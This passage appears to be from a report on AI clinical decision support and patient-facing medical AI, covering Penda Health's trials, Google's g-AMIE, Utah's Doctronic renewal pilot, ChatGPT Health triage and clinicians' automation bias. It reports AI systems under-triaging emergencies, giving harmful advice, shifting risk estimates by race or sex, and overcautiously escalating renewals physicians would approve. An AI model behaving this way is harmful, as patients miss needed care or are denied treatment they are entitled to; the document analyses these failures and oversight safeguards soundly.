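Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult's effect on patients' outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

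After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. An expert panel did find that the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes were better with the tool.

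The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice mostly or definitely safe in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians had no added incentives to use the tool, which may be closer to how most clinics would run it. With so few alerts followed in full, a modest effect on patients is not surprising.

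The tool does help in individual cases. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits it with helping her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

A checker can also add its own mistakes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version that gave advice only on request. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final notes, so the tool removed more risks than it introduced, but not by a wide margin.

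Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 cases from that version and found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be well under one in 1,000, so the two reviews probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. Penda's leaders cited the audit as one reason for their confidence in testing the tool more widely.

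## Scope limits and escalation in AI that deals directly with patients

A clinician can ignore a bad warning from Penda's AI Consult, but a patient often can't tell when a chatbot's advice is bad and may have nobody else to ask. Developers of language models that talk to patients therefore try to restrict what the model does, with a closed list of permitted tasks and rules for escalation, meaning when it must hand over to a person. They can also require a clinician to approve its advice before the patient sees it, and relax that requirement in stages as reviewed cases accumulate.

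A closed list comes closest to inherently safe design, and escalation is a form of fail-safe behaviour.

### The AI takes the history and a physician gives the advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, which works like this:

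1. The patient chats with g-AMIE, which asks about symptoms and medical history. It gives no individual advice.
2. g-AMIE writes up the conversation as a SOAP note, a standard medical format that ends with an assessment and a plan, and prepares a message for the patient.
3. A primary care physician reviews the case on a screen called the "clinician cockpit", which the team developed together with its intended users.
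4. The physician takes the clinical decision, and the patient receives advice only with the physician's authorisation.

The physician doesn't have to be present during the chat and can later review several cases in a row. That saves time, but the delay is dangerous if the patient is having a heart attack. Any design of this kind therefore needs an emergency exception to the rule against individual advice, so that the program still tells such a patient to call an ambulance.

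Google's team tested the system with actors playing patients and mainly judged the diagnoses and plans after the physician had approved them. The final plan is what matters to a patient, but a good one doesn't show whether the system's draft was good or the physician corrected a bad one. To test the approval step separately, researchers could plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remain after approval.

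### How Doctronic renews a prescription

In Utah, a language model has begun to take part in prescribing. The state can temporarily waive its own rules for companies that want to try out AI, and in January 2026 it let the company Doctronic start renewing prescriptions through a chatbot. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides had signed the previous October, sets out the steps:

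1. The program tells patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state.
2. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label.
3. The program looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
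5. The program either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, which the pharmacist sees marked as coming from an AI, or escalates the case to a physician.

Utah's AI prescription system is supposed to escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), patients whose prescription isn't eligible can get a free video consultation, so this fallback doesn't require travel, unlike the one in the Thai eye clinics.

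These rules depend heavily on what patients say about themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy record contains no laboratory results or diagnoses. If a patient taking an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable, the program will have that information only if the patient mentions it.

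The office considered requiring access to a patient's full medical record. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment, and note why any decline. One argument against a strict requirement was that it would exclude many of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. But these patients also lack a regular doctor who might notice what the program missed.

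### Choosing the drugs

The program may renew only drugs on a fixed list, which contains 192 drugs according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not start patients on a new drug or change their treatment. The state's memorandum says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah checked the list before the launch and had several more drugs removed.

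The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is not strict. The list of allowed drugs includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, although the same memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin, and doctors normally adjust levothyroxine using blood tests. The original list also included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The office proposed removing it in May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns.

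It also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs that would stay. For example, before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the program would ask about unusual bleeding, recent aspirin use and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and would have to see a physician after about 90 days. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the pilot that include removing one drug and making the process clearer for certain others.

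One advantage of a fixed list is that it cannot be changed by argument. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, reports that outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. It adds that "hard stops" prevent the program from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

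### From 250 patients to a monthly sample

The agreement widens the program's autonomy in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. If they still found none after 1,250 patients, the limit would be 0.24%. If the rate were 0.2% and the program handled 10,000 renewals a month in phase three, it would issue 20 dangerous renewals a month. A review of a 10% sample would cover about two of them, possibly weeks after the patients had started taking the drugs.

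Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, saying the company checks only 10% of cases. If so, doctors would have reviewed only about 350 of the first 1,250 patients, and the limit would be 0.86%. The agreement lists the figures Doctronic must report in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the program, but doesn't specify what results are needed to move to the next phase.

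A newer Utah pilot lets a program write initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the company Nolla Health began offering AI prescriptions for acne in September 2026. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the program prescribes on its own and a physician checks its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

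Even if the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, up to 3% of later ones could be wrong. That error rate would matter less for Nolla than for Doctronic, because Nolla's program can choose only from approved topical treatments, and a mistake with an acne cream is usually less serious than one with a blood thinner.

### What the reviewing doctors found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives Doctronic's results for the first five months. The program recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians thought that 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that would be:

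| | Physician satisfied with renewal | Physician wanted more information or care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Program escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |

Physicians would have held back 258 of these requests. The program escalated 193 of them, or 75%, and recommended renewing the other 65. Doctronic had a second physician review the cases where the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians was satisfied in 97% of the recommended renewals, so about 22 of the 65 satisfied neither. If only those 22 are counted as missed, the program escalated 193 of about 215 requests, or 90%.

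The second figure overstates the program's performance because the second physician reviewed only the renewals to which the first had objected, which could only improve the program's score. A second review of the other 655 renewals might have produced new objections.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The pilot's 91% figure is more informative because it measures performance on the actual task, though the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the program is safe to use independently.

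In the first three months, neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious safety incident to the state. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so these results come from a program in which a physician had to approve every renewal.

### Liability for a bad renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running the system safely and leaves patients' legal rights intact. Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline the physician whose name appears on a renewal solely for relying on the AI in that role.

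Doctronic's website terms contradicted some of this. They disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the state asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The slides list clearer liability terms among the pilot's changes. In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

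Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, which leaves much of the responsibility for oversight with the state.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

A general health chatbot can't be limited to a list of 192 permitted answers, so its safety depends much more on recognising when someone needs urgent care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people with worrying symptoms will ask it whether to go to hospital.

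Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how an AI health tool for the general public responds to medical cases. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes the design in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently assigned the cases to one of four levels of urgency, from non-urgent to emergency.

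Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis and patients close to respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. It did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. NDTV reports that it also handled moderate cases well, but that its crisis alerts for people with suicidal thoughts appeared inconsistently.

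In TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the researcher Isaac Kohane calls language models "least safe at the clinical extremes".

The 52% figure is less precise than 960 responses would suggest, because they came from only 60 cases. A few difficult emergencies, each repeated 16 times, could account for much of it. The test was also run in the product's first weeks. Reports of it name the product but not the model version, and there seems to be no published repeat on a later version. Afrasyab tested newer models for overconfidence, not triage.

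### Harmful advice and unequal treatment

A chatbot can also recommend the wrong treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests for this with real questions that physicians had sent electronically to specialists at a university hospital. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the worst of the 20 language models and four clinical AI tools tested showed a potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases. But the questions came from physicians, who know which details matter, and patients may leave those details out. In another study cited in *No-Harm-Jury*, physicians rated 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions as unsafe.

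*No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of language models to score answers for harm, because physicians can't read millions of them. Doctronic also has a language model review every patient conversation. Such reviews are a weak safeguard on their own. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which different models scoring the same answers agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.042, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

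UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports on MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that researchers, including Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia, put to 16 models. The article describes these only as a mix of proprietary, open-source and medical models, so it is hard to say how current they were. MedGuard covers fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. It doesn't test escalation directly, but two of its results matter for it:

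- When the researchers changed only a patient's race or sex, the models often changed their predictions of the patient's risk of death or costs. The average score for treating races equally was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. If a program escalates when it estimates a high risk, two patients with the same illness could get different advice.
- Instructions to behave safely produced small and inconsistent improvements. This is a good reason to enforce limits with separate software, like the hard stops in Utah, instead of asking the model to respect them.

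### Too many referrals or too few

The Mount Sinai team also counted over-triage, which sends people to hospital who don't need to go. If *p* is the probability that someone has an emergency, M the harm of missing it and V the harm of a needless visit, a chatbot should recommend emergency care when:

*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × V

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, a careful chatbot should send a patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore send many people who turn out to be fine.

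Suppose that 10,000 people describe their symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. One version of a chatbot misses 52% of emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did, and a more cautious one misses 10%. The rates of needless referral are invented:

| | Less cautious (2% needless) | More cautious (10% needless) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 48 | 90 |
| Emergencies missed | 52 | 10 |
| Needless visits | 198 | 990 |

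The cautious version finds 42 more emergencies but causes 792 more needless visits, or about 19 for each extra emergency found. That is worthwhile if missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit. But the harm from a needless visit (V) varies. In a full emergency department, each needless visit makes somebody with a real emergency wait longer, and if a miss is less than about 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the cautious version does more harm than good. Digital Health cites OpenAI figures of around 40 million people a day using the tool for health advice. If one in 100 of them went to hospital needlessly, that would be 400,000 extra visits a day.

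Overcaution does much less harm in Utah, where an unnecessary escalation usually leads to a video call. The state called it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, but a patient who doesn't make the call may run out of medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the program to approve more renewals. Unless the program also gets better information, such as recent laboratory results, approving more of the 87 cases it escalated unnecessarily will probably mean approving some of the 193 that physicians wanted to see.

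### Where doctors are scarce

Supporters of wider autonomy point out that many patients have no doctor to consult. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that clinicians covering for colleagues often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber. It cites an estimate that links failure to take prescribed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal program can prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting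 a prescription filled, including the cost of the drugs.

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned about only after the launch. They argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment, and that patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years without one. The state kept the pilot running because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a doctor.

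The state office acknowledges that missing records matter most in chronic disease, the kind of illness the program covers. A pharmacist giving an emergency refill may know the patient and can see if they look ill. Doctronic's physicians can talk to a patient in a remote county by video, but someone still has to draw blood for tests in person.

The list of tasks is also likely to grow. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny the original version got. Pavelle hopes to add some injected drugs once the system has proved safe. The state also has about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate.

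Wider autonomy is easiest to defend for a patient with stable blood pressure who would otherwise run out of tablets, and hardest for someone on a blood thinner whose kidneys may be getting worse. Early in the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. To find out whether patients benefit, the state could offer the program to a random half of eligible patients and compare how often each group runs out of medicine or ends up in hospital.

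## Clinicians as the last safeguard

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person, such as the nurse who receives COMPOSER's alert, the specialist who examines a blurred retina or the physician who approves a renewal in Utah. For that person to stop a mistake, four conditions have to hold. The clinician needs time to look at the output, has to notice that something is wrong, has to know better than the program, and has to be free to overrule it:

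share of errors stopped = share examined in time × share of those noticed × share of those where the clinician knows better × share of those overruled

If each share is 90%, the clinician stops 66% of the errors. If each is 80%, the figure is 41%.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. About 86% of the studies reported some benefit, mostly on short-term measures such as accuracy or speed. The proposed safety measures added training, ways to override the system, and monitoring, rather than treating human oversight as sufficient by itself. But few studies tested whether oversight prevented harm.

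### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the program gave no warning.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the first form. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

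| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI was fictitious, its 30% error rate was far above that of programs in use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

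*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations.

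Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be because right advice helped the group that received it. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

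Human experts can mislead doctors about as much as AI can. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

The second form of automation bias appeared in a study of ten NHS breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also describes. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had filled the test set with errors, but the result suggests that a missing mark can mislead a reader as badly as a wrong one.

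### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a more realistic experiment, with more encouraging results. Festor and colleagues placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, the two treatments the AI Clinician recommends. The doctor then saw a recommendation the researchers had invented, and said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give that dose automatically. For two of the patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

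The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 92% because it also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. That is generous, because doctors had asked for help with 40% of patients before they saw any recommendation. By the published percentages, doctors did not stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, and they asked for a senior opinion in about seven of those cases. They asked for one at about the same rate after unsafe recommendations in general, so doctors who missed the danger were no more likely than others to seek help.

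The conditions also favoured the doctors. They were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool on current patients. The unsafe doses were extreme and made up a third of the recommendations. Doctors who see one unsafe dose in 50 may be less watchful.

### Mistakes the doctor would have made anyway

A doctor who notices that an answer looks odd still needs to know the right one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%), a much more realistic error rate than in the experiments above.

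The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 readings. In 93, their diagnosis matched the AI's mistake, but in 81 of these the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In only 12 had the pathologist been right alone, so automation bias was probably less severe than it appears from the 93 matches.

The pathologists got at most 39 of the 120 readings right by themselves, and the AI's mistakes turned 12 of those right answers, or at least 31%, into wrong ones. Most of the safeguard's failures, though, happened because the case was hard for both the pathologists and the AI, like the cancers that radiologists and mammography programs both miss. The AI was still clearly useful overall, since about 15 readings went from wrong to right with its help for every one that became less accurate.

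### When the program withholds its answer

If wrong outputs mislead doctors, a program that abstains when it is likely to be wrong should protect them. Researchers who test abstention usually assume that, when the program abstains, doctors decide as well as they would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

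The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, whose causes can include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, alone or together. They handled three cases without AI and six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or abstained:

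| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diagnoses the AI showed. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong, so the abstention worked almost perfectly on the technical side, but patients would still have gone untreated.

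Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points above their rate without AI, compared with 13 points among the rest. This suggests that people can learn what an abstention means. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

### Explanations and warnings

Developers often propose explanations as the remedy. If the program shows which part of a scan or which laboratory result led to its answer, the doctor should be able to spot faulty reasoning. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displayed uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy, but 22 found that some formats added mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much, so some studies found both.

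Clinicians perform less well when the AI's advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy, even when the predictions came with visual explanations. It also cites research in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

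One reason may be that doctors don't use the explanations to look for mistakes. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 doctors in the simulated ward, where the screen showed four kinds of explanation. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the dose was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe, but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew 94 fixations with unsafe doses and 75 with safe ones, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Doctors had rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor test of whether it protects patients.

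The explanations may also be unreliable. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust in a wrong answer.

There is better evidence for warnings about specific answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy in tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

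The traffic light was in effect a second check, because it came from the average rating of three other language models. Those models could probably recognise many of the errors the researchers had planted, but they may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light could then be green. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the general accuracy figure contributed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such general information can reduce the influence of a biased AI, but its participants were 175 university students classifying invented tissue samples.

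### Finding polyps without the AI

The clinician also has to stay good at the task. An unpractised skill may decline unnoticed, just as the preset rate in an insulin pump may go out of date.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a program. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other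 differences.

The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. The researchers present this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance would also produce a larger fall in those centres, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

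The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so seasonal changes, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

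| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may lose vigilance while they alternate between working with and without AI, and regain it later.

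The results are also less contradictory than they look, because the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall almost as large as the Polish one. It extends to 24% lower odds of finding a polyp, which would mean a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. The figures for inexperienced doctors are imprecise too, because some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

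AI may leave clinicians' skills intact, or even help them learn. Pedersen's team cites a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but they compared only six doctors. Strong and colleagues found that few studies had mentioned loss of skill and none had tested it systematically over time.

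The Polish comparison is more relevant to a hospital whose AI stops working, because the doctors who take over will have been using the AI until it failed.

### Alerts and attention

A clinician who could recognise a mistake may still have no time to look for it. In the simulated ward, doctors with eye-tracking glasses spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, while PRAIM's radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal. The tasks differ, but a check that takes only seconds gives a clinician little time to reconsider.

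*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects people assessing tissue samples with AI support. Participants gave up a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but performance fell further than haste alone would explain, which suggests that the mistakes were larger. The paper reports few such cases, which limits this evidence.

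Alert fatigue develops when staff get so many false warnings that they stop giving each one proper attention. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently, shows how this can happen. Sánchez cites a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. At that rate, ten consecutive alerts have a 28% chance of all being false. If a proper check takes five minutes, staff spend about 42 minutes checking alerts for each real case they find. The figures are several years old, and newer systems can do much better.

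Dismissal rates in more recent deployments vary widely: about 6% for COMPOSER's alerts, 23% for Penda Health's red alerts and 52% for PRAIM's prompts.

None of these override rates is good or bad by itself. A doctor who dismissed 88% of the Epic model's alerts could have been right every time, while a very low rate may mean that people click "accept" without reading. To tell the difference, a hospital has to check a sample of overrides against the patients' outcomes.

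Overseeing AI also creates work that estimates of time saved leave out. According to Strong and colleagues, this work includes checking outputs, settling disagreements, dealing with false alarms and recording reasons. If a hospital uses the time AI saves to give each doctor more patients, doctors lose the time they need for these tasks.

### Freedom to overrule

In the simulated ward, the "nurse" made three scripted attempts to talk doctors out of their decision about an unsafe dose. Only two of the 38 changed their minds and allowed the dose, and both were junior. Pressure in practice may be stronger, since it can come from a senior colleague or from a hospital that has paid for the system.

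Instructions can also narrow a doctor's freedom. In the MASAI trial, doctors had to recall the highest-risk women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. This rule was chosen deliberately and applied under close supervision, but it shifts the burden of proof onto a doctor who disagrees.

The law may discourage disagreement too. Sánchez argues that a doctor who follows wrong AI advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring available information. Thirteen of the studies in Strong's review concluded that the clinician remains responsible. Some pointed out that developers and managers increasingly shape what the clinician sees, so they can be blamed for a decision that others largely determined.

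### Countermeasures and their evidence

**Recording the doctor's view first.** *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospital can then count how often clinicians changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's result, and the reverse. It is less certain that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result protects patients. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. PRAIM's prompts also came after the radiologist's own verdict, but that study did not compare them with earlier prompts. Recording a first decision adds little work when the doctor has to examine the patient anyway, but much more when the program is meant to spare the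 doctor a reading.

**Practice without AI.** The Polish study gives reason not to rely on practice alone. Its doctors regularly worked without AI, each doing about 34 such colonoscopies in the three months after AI was introduced, yet detection fell in those examinations. Practice might work better with feedback on what the doctor missed. It would at least let a hospital measure the skill, but only by pooling results across a department, because the hospital would need about 800 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

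**Planted test cases.** A hospital could occasionally insert a wrong output to see whether staff catch it, with a second person ready to stop it before it affects treatment. The experiments above show that planted errors can measure vigilance, but they don't show that planting errors regularly improves it. Even if a doctor catches all of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15% by the rule of three. Too many planted errors would take time from patients and teach staff to distrust a good program.

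Nurses seldom dismissed COMPOSER's rare alerts, but this may be because COMPOSER was a better program than Epic's, not because it gave fewer alerts. Nobody varied the number of alerts while keeping everything else the same. Raising the threshold of a poor model would reduce alerts but make it miss even more cases. The NHS readers' results also suggest that staff who trust a program may look less carefully at a patient for whom it gives no alert.

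### When overruling makes the result worse

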